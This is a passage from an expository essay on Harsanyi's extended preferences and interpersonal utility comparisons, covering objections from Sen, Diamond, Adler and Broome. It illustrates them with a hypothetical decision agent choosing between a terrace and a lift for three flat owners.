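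To see how *v* determines *k*, suppose an informed Chloe is the observer. The agent asks her which of the nine extended alternatives is worst and which is best. She would least like to be Ana with the money in the bank, because Ana works from home in a dark flat and longs to sit outside. She would most like to be Ben with the lift. The agent gives the worst alternative the value 0 and the best the value 1.

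The agent then asks Chloe to imagine a gamble between the best and worst alternatives, and to say what chance of the best would make it exactly as good as being Ana with a terrace for certain. She answers 90%, so being Ana with a terrace gets 0.9. She likewise puts being Ben with the money in the bank at 0.7, being herself with the lift at 0.8 and being herself with the money in the bank at 0.5. The agent can work out the other three numbers from the owners' answers. For example, Ana put the lift 40% of the way from the bank to the terrace. Being Ana has a value of 0 with the money in the bank and 0.9 with the terrace, so it has a value of 0.36 with the lift.

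| *v* | Terrace | Lift | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Being Ben | 0.76 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Being Chloe | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Going from the bank to her favourite project is worth 0.9 to Ana. The same change is worth 0.3 each to Ben and Chloe. So *k* is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the terrace wins. If Chloe had answered 70% instead of 90% to the question about being Ana with a terrace, *k* would have been 7/3 and the projects would have tied.

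The agent can still change the zero and the unit of *v*, but only for all nine alternatives at once. Doubling every number in the table, or adding 5 to each, leaves *k* at 3. With three separate utility functions, it could double Ben's numbers without changing Ana's.

The table also contains level comparisons. Ben with the lift is better off than Ana with the terrace, and he is also better off than Ana under the lift and under the bank. The average doesn't depend on these levels, only on how much each of them gains. An agent that preferred maximin could use the same table and would choose the terrace too, because the terrace leaves nobody below 0.62 while the lift leaves Ana at 0.36. Rawls thought people who did not know who they were would choose by maximin. Harsanyi's observer follows ordinary decision theory, so she would accept a small risk of being badly off for a large enough gain elsewhere.

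Knowledge of psychology can supplement Chloe's imagination. Harsanyi writes the extended utility function as $V(A_i, R_i)$, where $A_i$ is the position of person *i*, meaning the resources available to her, and $R_i$ lists the psychological traits that explain why her tastes differ from other people's. Genes, education and experience shape these traits, and *V* stands for the psychological laws that connect traits and positions with utility. An observer who knew those laws could calculate Ana's utility from her position and traits. In practice, observers have only a rough estimate of the laws and will make mistakes, especially about people from cultures very unlike their own.

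Harsanyi thinks that such mistakes do not make the comparisons meaningless, and that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He concedes that some cases may be too hard to judge. If a group of people claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it deeply or are fooling themselves. A terrace is an ordinary enough pleasure to avoid this problem, but an agent that served an art collective might face it.

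### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Chloe's numbers, like Ana's 0.4, may partly reflect her feelings about risk. Sen based an objection on this in the 1970s, and John Weymark later formalised it. The sums in Harsanyi's theorems are of lottery utilities, and they need not match sums of well-being unless Bernoulli's hypothesis is true.

The difference can change the decision. Suppose that Chloe is very averse to risk, and that the true well-being in each of the nine alternatives is the cube of her number for it. The order of the nine stays the same, because larger numbers have larger cubes. But total well-being is now about 1.41 with the terrace and 1.56 with the lift. An agent that added up well-being would build the lift, while Harsanyi's observer would still choose the terrace. In effect, she adds up the cube roots of people's well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for those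 who are worse off.

Harsanyi never accepted that there was a problem here. In his reply he accused Sen of recommending terminology that amounted to "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Sen thought introspection gave him a good idea of how large the gaps in someone's welfare were, whether or not that idea matched anybody's choices under risk.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen's idea of welfare is definite enough for Harsanyi to contradict. She imagines a team carrying cubic packages through doorways of various sizes. One member asks whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone agrees about which packages are bigger, but the question has no answer until somebody says whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. In her view, "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People agreed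 well enough about which lives were better, but the word did not pick out one scale for how much better. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose the lottery scale, much as a physicist can decide that "mass" will mean rest mass.

She also gives a reason to prefer the lottery scale to some of its rivals. Measuring the gap between two levels of pleasure by counting the distinct states in between, for example, could give a large gap between levels that hardly differ in importance. Lottery utilities come from rankings of better and worse prospects, so they at least bear on how much a change matters. She admits that her case about the word's meaning is inconclusive. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still denies that their proposal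 gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

How much this matters to the agent depends on why it is adding things up. If it accepts the premises about the impartial observer, it should choose the option with the highest average *v*, and it can leave open whether *v* counts as well-being. If it started from the belief that it should maximise total well-being, and could measure that independently, Greaves's reply would give it no reason to change its measurements. However, her argument concerns gaps within one person's life, and she explicitly sets aside comparisons between people. Even if she were entirely right against Sen and Weymark, *k* would still have to come from the extended preferences.

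### The coin toss

The premise that overall rankings obey expected utility theory also has a drawback. Suppose that the building has one spare parking space, which would benefit Ana and Ben equally and Chloe not at all. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben. Since a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, tossing a coin for the space is also as good as giving it to Ana outright.

Many people would think the toss better, because it gives Ben a chance. But the impartial observer has no reason to prefer it, since her chance of being the owner who gets the space is one in three whether it goes to Ana or the coin decides. Diamond (1967) raised this objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article.

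Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted random choice makes anything fairer. Even if it did, he added, the lottery of life had already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. This may not console Ben, because no such lottery actually took place.

A better answer is to describe the outcomes more fully. Ben will probably mind losing a fair draw less than seeing the agent hand the space to Ana. If so, losing after a toss is a different outcome from losing without one, and has a higher utility for him. The agent can take account of that without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. The same goes for a conscript army whose morale depends on whether the draft was fair. But this answer covers only the effects of fairness on people's lives. Someone who thinks that the agent wrongs Ben by skipping the toss, even if he never finds out, has to reject the premise.

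Diamond's point applies beyond exact ties. If a coin toss is clearly better than giving Ana the space when both people would benefit equally, it should still be better when she would benefit slightly more. Maximizing a simple sum, however, always gives her the space. Over many small decisions like this, Ana could win every time by a tiny margin.

### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Chloe's four answers concern gambles that nobody can offer her, because no lottery can turn her into Ben. The agent can therefore never check her answers against her choices in real gambles. If "preference" means only a disposition to choose, as it does in some economics, she has no extended preferences.

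Greaves and Lederman reply that preferences in the ordinary sense do not need to be linked to choice. They borrow Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well although nothing can cure her. It is also good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and people usually understand what this means.

It is harder to say what Chloe's preference is about. Chloe and Ben are different people, and they couldn't possibly be the same person. This is a problem for the obvious suggestion, that she prefers a state of affairs in which Chloe is Ben and has a lift to one in which Chloe is Ana and has a terrace. Chloe knows that she couldn't be Ben, so she can't be making an excusable mistake about what is possible, as someone might about an unproved theorem.

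Harsanyi described the exercise as "imaginative empathy", in which the observer imagines herself in another person's position, with his taste, education and social background. Adler objects that the observer cannot take on some of another person's attributes. His example is Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to compare a life of Cleopatra with a life of Shakespeare. Sue could have been rich or poor, and perhaps a queen or a playwright, but plausibly she could not have been born in the first century BC. If so, she could not have been the lover of Julius Caesar, and imaginative empathy would require her to rank two lives she could not have lived.

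One response is to set such attributes aside and let Sue imagine having all of Cleopatra's properties that Sue could have had. For the owners this would often be harmless, since Ana's date of birth has little to do with how much she would enjoy a terrace. But it can also exclude an attribute that matters. Suppose Ben needs the lift because of a genetic condition, and nobody could have had different genes and still been the same person. When Chloe imagines Ben's life without the attributes she could not have had, she leaves out his reason for wanting a lift.

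Adler also objects that an observer may have the wrong kind of preference. Chloe might prefer to be Ben because he spends his weekends nursing a sick neighbour and she thinks it morally better to be such a person. Her preference would then show that she admires Ben, without showing that he is well off.

### Replacing empathy with sympathy

Adler proposes keeping the ranking of lives but basing it on sympathy. Chloe remains herself and cares about the other owners for their own sakes, so she can ask which project she would want for Ana without having to imagine the impossible situation of being Ana. Comparisons between different people then rest on her judgements about their well-being, such as that Ben with a lift is better off than Ana with a terrace. The morally admirable weekends don't affect the ranking as long as Chloe considers only how well Ben's life goes for Ben.

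This is close to what people do when they decide who should get a spare concert ticket, and an agent could easily ask for such a judgement. Greaves and Lederman object that these judgements are beliefs, not preferences. If Chloe believes that Ben is better off than Ana, something must make her belief true or false, and on a preference-satisfaction theory that should be a preference.

They also argue against treating preferences as a kind of belief. If Chloe's preferring the lift just meant believing that it was better for her, then on a preference-satisfaction theory it would be better for her because she believed it was. But surely something isn't good for someone just because it is thought to be, even if being cool is perhaps a matter of being thought cool.

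Even so, Adler's proposal could be useful to an agent. Chloe knows her neighbours, and her judgements about them are evidence about how much each would gain, whatever well-being turns out to be. But this makes her judgements only evidence for *k*, whereas in Harsanyi's theory extended preferences were supposed to determine what *k* is.

### The amnesiac and the veil of ignorance

Voorhoeve suggests another reading, which Greaves and Lederman discuss. If Chloe had severe amnesia and had forgotten who she was, we could sensibly ask whether she would rather learn that she is Ana and about to get a terrace, or that she is Ben and about to get a lift, since either could be true as far as she knows. Her extended preference is then which piece of news she would prefer.

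Voorhoeve himself worries that the reading depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The amnesiac must still have some preferences, or she could not prefer one piece of news to the other. If being the same person required having broadly similar preferences, and Ana's were utterly unlike hers, she could work out that she was not Ana. Greaves and Lederman find it implausible that personal identity requires so much similarity. They add that the amnesiac could have preferences without knowing what they are, and so be unable to compare them with Ana's.

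Adler objects instead that amnesia removes self-knowledge, which informed preferences require along with knowledge of the options. Chloe, for instance, ought to know whether she values independence only because her parents drilled it into her, so that she can decide whether to trust that preference. So the observer can treat being Ana as a real possibility only by becoming less informed than Harsanyi's theory requires.

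### Preferences over centred worlds

Greaves and Lederman prefer an account that does without the amnesia and starts from a puzzle about belief. The philosopher John Perry once noticed that someone was spilling sugar in a supermarket, but didn't realise that he was the one doing it. If he had also forgotten his own name, he could have learned from a security guard that John Perry was making a mess and still have done nothing. He straightened the sack in his trolley because he came to think "I am making a mess". In a similar case from David Lewis, a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson and Hume are different men, but he is deluded about which of them he is.

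Beliefs of this kind are self-locating. They concern the believer's own place in the world, as well as what the world is like. A centred world is a simple device for describing them. It is a pair (*w*, *i*), where *w* is a complete possible world and *i* is an individual in it, called the centre. Take the possible world in which the agent builds the terrace, with every detail filled in, down to the owners' tastes and the footsteps above Chloe's bed. That one world gives three centred worlds:

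$$(\text{terrace}, \text{Ana}) \qquad (\text{terrace}, \text{Ben}) \qquad (\text{terrace}, \text{Chloe})$$

The same things happen in all three, which differ only in whose position is marked, like copies of one map with the "you are here" arrow in different places. The belief that the terrace exists is true at all three, but the belief "someone is walking above my bedroom" is true only at the one centred on Chloe.

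Preferences can have the same structure. When Chloe prefers being Ben with a lift to being Ana with a terrace, she ranks (lift, Ben) above (terrace, Ana). The world in the first pair contains Ben with a lift and Chloe as a separate person living near him. Such a world is possible, since no one in it has to be identical to anyone else. In the table of *v*, each of the nine entries for being one of the owners is the number for one such centred world. Chloe's ordinary preferences appear in her own row, because an ordinary preference is a comparison in which the centre stays the same.

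This also explains why Chloe needs no amnesia to have preferences about being Ben. She cannot sensibly believe that she is Ben while knowing that she is Chloe, but she can prefer something she knows to be false, as a sick person can prefer to be well. Greaves and Lederman think that any adequate account of "I am making a mess" will also make sense of extended preferences. They do not insist on centred worlds, and one of them doubts that centred worlds are the best treatment of cases like Perry's.

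Adler had considered a self-locating reading two years earlier and rejected it. He argues that because Sue Dean knows who she is, she can entertain "I am Cleopatra" only as make-believe, and that what people like in fiction is a poor guide to what is good for them. For example, Sue would prefer to live to 80 as a contented accountant, but she might prefer a story in which she becomes an addict, loses everything, and dies in a street fight just after resolving to quit.

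Adler is right that people can rank lives as stories, but Sue's example concerns two lives she could live herself. She can evidently tell wanting to live a life from wanting to read about it. It is not obvious why she would lose that ability when the lives are Cleopatra's and Shakespeare's, although she may find them harder to imagine. Because of Adler's warning, the agent should ask Chloe which life she would rather have, and check that she isn't choosing one just because it is more dramatic.

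So the agent's four questions to Chloe make sense, and her answers put *k* at 3. Ana's answers to the same questions might put it at 1.

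## Whether everyone has the same extended preferences

The agent would build the terrace if it used Chloe's answers, which put *k* at 3, and the lift if it used Ana's, which put *k* at 1. Harsanyi thought that two people who had all the facts and reasoned well could not disagree like this. Greaves and Lederman call his claim the Principle of Full Coincidence: everyone has the same extended preferences, or at least would if they were informed and rational.

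If Full Coincidence is true, the agent needs only one table of extended utilities. As Greaves and Lederman explain, a preference-satisfaction theorist could then say that the ranking of lives from better to worse just is the ranking everybody shares. If people also shared their preferences over lotteries, the same table would fix *k*. If Ana's and Chloe's answers differed, somebody must have missed a fact or made a mistake, and the agent could keep briefing them until their answers matched.

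Without Full Coincidence, even a level comparison is hard to justify. In her table, Chloe prefers being Ben with a lift to being Ana with a terrace. On the preference-satisfaction theory, being Ben with a lift would therefore be better for Chloe. But the agent has to determine whether Ben with a lift is better off than Ana with a terrace. Broome points out that this requires a further step, which is possible only if people's extended preferences agree. If Ana has the opposite preference, the theory implies that being Ana with a terrace would be better for Ana than being Ben with a lift. The agent then has no reason to base its comparison on Chloe's preference rather than Ana's.

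### The causal argument

Harsanyi sketched an argument for Full Coincidence in 1955 and gave the full version in his 1977 book. The economists Jan Tinbergen, in 1957, and Serge-Christophe Kolm, in 1972, put forward similar arguments. Suppose that one person would rather have a life of adventure and another a life of quiet contemplation. Their tastes differ for a reason, such as their genes, their education or what has happened to them. Someone who knew all these causes and the laws of psychology could predict what each of them would prefer, and two people subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. So a single function describes everyone:

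$$u(x; \varphi)$$

Here *x* is a way of life and *φ* is a complete list of the causes that shape a person's preferences. The function needs no label for the person, because *φ* already contains everything that makes her preferences differ from other people's.

The next step is to put whatever makes two people different "within the object of the preferences", in Kolm's words, so that it becomes part of what they compare. A comparison between adventure and quiet then becomes a comparison between a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure and the history that produced it, and a quiet life, with the taste and history that go with that. Arrow does the same with wine. His list of goods includes both the wine and the ability to enjoy it and tell one bottle from another, and he concludes that everyone should have the same utility function over the complete list.

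If everything that made the two people disagree is now part of what they are judging, nothing seems left to make them disagree. Kolm calls the preference they supposedly share a "fundamental preference". This conclusion suited economists who wanted to avoid value judgements, because psychologists could in principle discover the shared preference by observing people.

The wine example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Someone who loves wine and someone who hates it may well agree that drinking wine is better with a taste for it than without one, but they agree because both value enjoyment. Two people who value different things might disagree about how good a wine lover's life is as a whole, even if they had a full description of the wine lover's tastes.

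### Causes and objects of preference

Broome rejects the step that moves the causes. He starts with a person who cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and who cares more about comfort as she gets older. If *t* is her age, this function represents her preferences:

$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100} \ln c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right) \ln e$$

At 25 she gives comfort a weight of one quarter, and at 75 a weight of three quarters. The semicolon separates two kinds of variable. Comfort and excitement are objects of her preference, so she prefers any change in them that raises *U*. Her age is a cause of her preference, and the function doesn't show whether she likes being that age.

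To see this, divide *U* by *t*/100:

$$V(c, e; t) = \ln c + \left(\frac{100}{t} - 1\right) \ln e$$

At any given age this means dividing by a fixed positive number, so *V* ranks every combination of comfort and excitement exactly as *U* does and describes the same effect of age on her tastes. But if she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both 25 and 50, *U* rises from 3.79 to 3.89 between those ages, while *V* falls from 15.16 to 7.78. We therefore can't take the rise in *U* to show that she likes getting older, because by the same reasoning the fall in *V* would show that she dislikes it.

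More generally, two functions represent the same preferences with the same causes whenever

$$V(x; \varphi) = f\big(U(x; \varphi), \varphi\big)$$

and *f* increases with its first argument. The rescaling can differ from one value of *φ* to another, so comparisons across different values of *φ* carry no information about what anybody prefers.

Broome allows that people have preferences about the things that shape their preferences. Ana longs for a terrace partly because her flat is dark, and she would also prefer a brighter flat. The darkness is a cause of one preference and the object of another. These roles are separate, but because one thing can have both, the mistake is easy to miss, as his next example shows.

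Suppose that comfort is addictive, so that the weight a person gives it depends on how much she already has. Write *h* for the comfort she is having now. Her utility function is the same as before with *h* in place of *t*:

$$U(c, e; h) = \frac{h}{100} \ln c + \left(1 - \frac{h}{100}\right) \ln e$$

One life has 60 units of comfort and 45 of excitement, (60, 45), and another has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, (40, 60). The table gives the utility of both lives, first for someone who now has 60 units of comfort and then for someone who now has 40. It shows both *U* and a rescaled version, *V*, which is *U* divided by *h*/100.

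| | *U*, now has 60 | *U*, now has 40 | *V*, now has 60 | *V*, now has 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 45) | 3.98 | 3.92 | 6.63 | 9.80 |
| (40, 60) | 3.85 | 3.93 | 6.42 | 9.83 |

The numbers within each column represent real preferences, and *U* and *V* agree about them. Someone who has 60 units of comfort prefers (60, 45), and someone who has 40 narrowly prefers (40, 60). Each prefers the life with the amount of comfort she is used to.

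It is tempting to ask which life is better overall, once each comes with the tastes it produces. Since *c* and *h* both stand for amounts of comfort, they can be merged into one variable:

$$W(c, e) = \frac{c}{100} \ln c + \left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right) \ln e$$

This function gives (60, 45) a value of 3.98 and (40, 60) a value of 3.93, so the comfortable life appears to be better. But doing the same to *V* produces

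$$W'(c, e) = \ln c + \left(\frac{100}{c} - 1\right) \ln e$$

which gives 6.63 and 9.83, so the exciting life appears to be much better. *U* and *V* represent the same preferences, so *W* and *W′* have an equal claim to rank the two lives, and they rank them in opposite orders. Broome concludes that neither has any claim at all. Each compares a number from one column of the table with a number from another, and no person's preferences connect the columns.

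A merged function can even contradict a preference that everyone has. Everyone in this example prefers more comfort if excitement stays the same, so everyone prefers (60, 60) to (40, 60). Yet *W′* assigns 6.82 to (60, 60) and 9.83 to (40, 60). *W* has the same problem at higher levels of excitement. With 200 units of excitement, it assigns 4.58 to a life with 60 units of comfort and 4.65 to one with 40.

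The economist Menahem Yaari made this mistake in a 1978 model of addiction. In Broome's simplified version, a person drinks $w_1$ of whisky today and will consume $w_2$ of whisky and $b_2$ of bread tomorrow. Her utility tomorrow is $w_1 w_2 + b_2$, so the more she drinks today, the more she will want whisky tomorrow. If $w_2$ is 3 and $b_2$ is 4, doubling today's whisky from 1 to 2 raises tomorrow's utility from 7 to 10. Yaari assumed that a rise like this was good for her, other things being equal. But dividing the utility function by $w_1$ gives $w_2 + b_2/w_1$, which represents the same preferences tomorrow and falls from 7 to 5. Broome adds that Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

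### The same mistake about other people's lives

Extended preferences need a longer function, because their objects include personal characteristics. Broome writes it as

$$U(x, \chi; \varphi)$$

where *x* stands for the conditions of a life, *χ* for the characteristics of the person living it, and *φ* for the causes acting on whoever is making the comparison. When Chloe considers being Ana, *χ* contains Ana's longing to sit outside. *φ* still contains Chloe's own upbringing and character, which influence what Chloe thinks of a life spent longing to sit outside.

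The same kinds of trait therefore appear twice. The causal argument relies on treating this repetition as redundant, dropping *φ* and evaluating each life with the traits of the person who lives it. The result is another merged function, although it looks like a ranking that everyone shares because it depends only on *x* and *χ*. It takes the value of Ana's life from a utility function shaped by Ana's traits and the value of Ben's life from one shaped by Ben's, so a higher number for Ben's life does not show that anyone prefers it.

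Harsanyi's formula $V(A_i, R_i)$, in which a person's own traits help to determine the utility of her position, has the same defect if its values are supposed to represent preferences. Suppose that psychologists found laws that predicted every choice the three owners would make, including their choices between gambles. Doubling the utilities for everyone with Ana's traits would double *k* but leave the predicted choices unchanged. The laws would therefore still leave us free to choose each person's unit, which is what made *k* a problem in the first place.

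An AI developer could make the mistake Broome describes when using a reward model that takes a description of the user as an extra input. Such a model can learn that Ana likes terraces and Ben likes lifts. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, predicted choices depend only on differences between scores for the same user, so adding 5 to every score for users like Ben would leave all the predictions unchanged. The developer would make Broome's mistake if they noticed that users like Ben had higher scores and concluded that those users were better off.

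Kolm seems to have thought that people escape the influence of a cause of their preferences when they treat it as an object of preference. Broome calls this a fantasy and gives himself as a counterexample. He prefers being an academic, with an academic's characteristics and working conditions, to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because an academic has some chance of making a worthwhile contribution to knowledge. He knows that he would not value knowledge as much if he were a financial adviser, but his preference reflects the value he places on it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

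In a later version of the example, which Greaves and Lederman take from Broome's 1998 paper, Olga values understanding more than money and Neil values money more than understanding. Adding Neil's love of high earnings to the description of a banker's life does not make Olga prefer that life, because she sees little value even in earning a high salary and loving it. Neil likewise sees little value in being an academic who loves academic work. Including their whole histories in the descriptions would not make them agree either, because Olga's own history would still shape how she judges the lives described.

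### When nothing of the observer is left

Broome finds another argument for Full Coincidence mixed in with Harsanyi's, one that does not depend on the causes of preference, and thinks Arrow may be relying on it too. Suppose Chloe imagines living in Ben's conditions with all of Ben's characteristics. If "characteristics" covers every aspect of a personality, nothing of Chloe's personality remains in the life she imagines. That life would therefore be exactly as good for Chloe, or for Ana if she imagined it, as it is for Ben. So being Ben with a lift is better for Chloe than being Ana with a terrace if and only if it is better for Ana and for everyone else. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all prefer the same one of the two lives.

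Broome accepts all of this except the last step, which uses the preference-satisfaction theory. He considers two ways to defend that step.

The view that a life is better for a person *because* she prefers it is plausible for Chloe's preferences about her own life. Applied to other people's lives, it would mean that Ben with a lift is better off than Ana with a terrace because Chloe would rather be Ben. If Chloe changed her mind, Ana would become better off than Ben, although nothing in either of their lives had changed. Appealing to the preference of all informed people, and not just Chloe's, would assume that informed people share a preference, which the argument was supposed to prove.

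One could argue more modestly that what is good for people does not depend on their preferences, and that people generally prefer what is good for them. But people who are ignorant or confused often prefer what is bad for them. The second claim is plausible only for informed and rational preferences, so the argument can show at most that everyone has the same extended preferences when informed and rational, as Arrow and Harsanyi acknowledge. It also gives up the idea that preferences make lives good, which was the reason for turning to extended preferences.

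### Whether more information would bring agreement

Even the limited conclusion seems wrong to Broome. He doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational or missing facts. They have different values, and he doubts that either person's values are objectively mistaken.

Some of their disagreement might disappear if they learned more. An academic may imagine that financial advisers are miserable, and an adviser may think that academics have long holidays. Suppose that both now have accurate descriptions of the two lives. They agree that the academic's life contains 7 units of contribution to knowledge and 2 of material comfort, and that the adviser's contains 1 and 8. If *w* is the weight that someone gives to knowledge and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to comfort, the two lives are worth

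$$\text{academic: } 2 + 5w \qquad \text{adviser: } 8 - 7w$$

With a weight *w* of 0.7, the academic's life is worth 5.5 and the adviser's 3.1. With a *w* of 0.3, they are worth 3.5 and 5.9. The two people disagree about *w*, so neither would find an error by checking the other's figures.

Perhaps they need experience and not just descriptions. But if the academic spent a year advising clients while the adviser spent it at a university, each might come to love the other's work. They would then be better informed but still disagree, with their positions reversed.

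When two people's extended preferences differ, a theorist could call one of them irrational for having the wrong values, but a preference-satisfaction theory allows only a structural standard of rationality. Broome suspects that defenders of Full Coincidence unknowingly assume that the goodness of a life consists in a single thing, such as happiness or satisfaction, and that each life contains a definite amount of it. People could then disagree only about how much each life contains, and full information would settle that. But if there are several kinds of good, people can know how much of each kind a life contains and still disagree about how much each kind matters.

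Harsanyi could object that Broome's example uses the wrong kind of preference. Contributing to knowledge benefits other people, and the academic may only admire those who do it, as Chloe might admire Ben for nursing his neighbour. People might agree more about how well a life goes for the person living it. This is a fair objection to the academic's stated reason, but the same disagreement arises if the goods are comfort and excitement, which are plainly good for the person who has them. Greaves and Lederman also think Full Coincidence fails for self-interested preferences, unless the theorist adds another account of what is good for people.

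The owners could disagree in the same way about *k*. Suppose Ben needs the lift to leave the building without help, and Ana and Chloe both know how often he would go out and how he feels when he can't. Ana gives great weight to that kind of independence, even in someone else's life. Chloe gives more weight to time outdoors in the sun. Neither has missed anything, so Chloe could keep her 3 and Ana her 1 whatever the agent told them.

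People's values do overlap. Broome is sure that some lives are objectively better than others, and doubts only that every pair of lives has an objective ranking. If one project would save Ben's home and another would give Ana slightly more afternoon sun, all three owners would probably judge that Ben would gain more. The failure of Full Coincidence matters most to an agent when the gains are closer in size and different in kind, as with a terrace and a lift.

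Broome has since developed this view. In *Publications to 5 July 2023*, he summarises a paper in which he calls the goodness of a life a "nebulous" property and says it is obvious that some pairs of lives have no determinate ranking (Broome, 2023). In another paper on the list, he argues that such gaps are a kind of vagueness, as when there is no definite answer about which of two colours is redder. This makes the owners' problem harder in one respect, since there may be no exact value of *k* to discover. But the agent might not need one. If *k* were indeterminate between 1 and 2, the lift would still win, because the terrace wins only if *k* exceeds about 2.33.

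Later work on extended preferences does not always assume that people share them. Voorhoeve sorts people into "preference types", such as people with an artist's preferences and people with a banker's. Two people belong to the same type only if they have the same limited preferences and the same extended preferences. Both kinds of preference are already informed, so in his scheme an artist and a banker can disagree without either being mistaken.

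### Local expertise

Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and John Roemer agree with Arrow and Harsanyi that people's extended preferences would coincide at most when they are informed and rational. According to Broome, they developed a theory to overcome this limit in *Deducing interpersonal comparability from local expertise* (1991). Chloe, for example, may know little about being a monk or a fighter pilot, but she can probably judge the lives of people much like herself. If everyone can do the same, a chain of comparisons between similar people might allow comparisons between very different ones.

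For example, the agent could look for a neighbour, Dev, who resembles both Ana and Chloe. If Dev knows that a unit of Ana's utility is worth 1.5 of his, and that a unit of his is worth 2 of Chloe's, then a unit of Ana's is worth 3 of Chloe's, and nobody has had to compare Ana with Chloe directly. But small errors would compound over a longer chain. If each of ten links overstated the ratio by 10%, the final figure would be about 2.6 times too high.

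A chain of this kind deals with ignorance about distant lives, but it does not remove differences in values. In a row of people whose lives and values change gradually from those of an academic to those of a financial adviser, the academic may slightly prefer her own life to her neighbour's, while the neighbour slightly prefers his own. They disagree even though each is an expert on both lives. The chain can produce a single scale only if neighbours agree wherever their expertise overlaps, which is a local version of Full Coincidence. This assumption is weaker than agreement about all lives and may hold for people with similar values, but Broome's objection still applies to it.

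### If Harsanyi meant felt satisfaction

Harsanyi often writes about people's "satisfaction", which can mean that the world is as they prefer it to be or that they feel satisfied. Greaves and Lederman agree with a referee that some of his discussions, especially of how a person's history affects her, suggest he means the feeling. Arrow's remark about wine also concerns what determines a person's satisfaction. Kolm commented on Broome's paper, and Broome replied. Kolm's *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"* (1995) describes these preferences as interpersonally comparable, ordinal and "eudemonistic", a word that usually refers to happiness or well-being.

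The causal argument is much stronger if it is about a feeling. Ana's position and traits are then both causes of how satisfied she feels, and neither is an object of preference, so the argument no longer depends on ignoring the semicolon. If psychological laws connected positions and traits with amounts of felt satisfaction, the same laws would apply to everyone. Doubling the numbers for people with Ana's traits would then make a false claim about how satisfied they feel. In the example of comfort and excitement, at most one of *W* and *W′* could match people's feelings, and good enough measurements would show which, if either, does.

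But this would be a shared scale of satisfaction, not a shared preference. Broome's academic could accept that financial advisers feel more satisfied and still prefer to be an academic. To conclude that the adviser was better off, the agent would have to assume that well-being consists in feeling satisfied. That assumption is close to hedonism and conflicts with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. And if Kolm's preferences are only ordinal, they rank lives without measuring the gaps between them. A maximin agent could use that ranking, but a utilitarian agent could not get a value for *k* from it.

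### Comparisons that do not rest on preferences

In his 1998 paper, Broome argues that ordinalism, which takes all information about well-being from preferences, rules out comparing different people's well-being. He concludes that ordinalism is false, because we can plainly make such comparisons. Rudolf Schüssler replied in the same volume with *Wish You Were Me*. Broome still thinks the comparisons are possible in *Lessons from economics*, where he describes the belief that nobody can compare different people's well-being as a "surprising view" to which economists' reliance on preferences has led them.

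Broome's 1998 paper also suggests a basis for comparison other than preferences. He accepted the second argument up to the step that introduces preferences. If all of a person's characteristics are included, asking whether Ben is better off than Ana amounts to asking which of two lives is better. Someone can try to answer that by considering what is good in each life, without asking who would prefer to live it. In *Why economics needs ethical theory*, Broome (2008) argues that economists use preferences to avoid making value judgements themselves, and that they should instead base their recommendations on their best ethical judgement.

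In cost-benefit analysis, economists can ask people for their preferences between whole options, or they can ask about the parts of each option and use a theory of how the values of the parts combine. Broome argues for the second, structured approach because he thinks cost-benefit analysis should aim to find the best option. The agent could likewise ask the owners about light, noise and being able to leave the building, and combine their answers according to an explicit theory. The owners could then see which judgement had decided the matter and dispute it. They could also reasonably ask why the agent's theory, or its developer's, should settle how much Ben's independence matters compared with Ana's evenings in the sun.

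Other philosophers have tried to keep well-being dependent on what people want. Barrett argues that subjectivists can avoid the conceptual problem of comparing people if they replace preferences with desires. A preference only places one thing above another in a person's ranking, while a desire might have a strength that can be compared with the strength of someone else's. The theory can't simply count satisfied desires because, as Greaves and Lederman point out, someone gains more from getting a good job she badly wants than from getting a bicycle she would quite like, although each satisfies one desire. Van der Deijl and Brouwer agree with Barrett that desires avoid the conceptual problem, but object that no version of the theory deals plausibly with people who gain or lose desires. Barrett has defended one version against them. Under his proposal, the agent would still have to find out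 how strong Ana's and Ben's desires are, and it could not learn this from their choices between gambles.

If an agent uses extended preferences and assumes Full Coincidence, the main danger is that it will treat disagreement as a mistake. It might ask only Chloe, adopt her table and take any different answers from Ana as a sign that Ana needs another briefing. It could instead ask both of them for their reasons. If Ana wrongly believes that Ben already has a stairlift, the agent can correct her and ask again. If she says that she understands Ben's situation but gives more weight than Chloe does to being able to go out alone, there is nothing to correct, and the agent has two informed scales that support different projects.

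## Whether others must accept a person's ranking of her own life

Ana and Chloe disagree about how Ana's gains compare with the other owners', but they could also disagree about Ana's life alone. In Chloe's table of extended utilities, being Ana is worth 0.90 with the terrace and 0.36 with the lift. The agent calculated the second number without asking Chloe, using Ana's own view that the lift is 40% of the way from the bank to the terrace. If it had asked, Chloe might have said 0.95, because she would rather be Ana with the lift than with the terrace, even after imagining how much Ana longs to sit outside.

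The agent could safely skip the question only if an informed and rational Chloe must rank Ana's possible lives as Ana does. This condition, Acceptance, is weaker than Full Coincidence. It places no requirement on how Chloe compares any of Ana's lives with any of Ben's.

### Harsanyi's condition and Sen's

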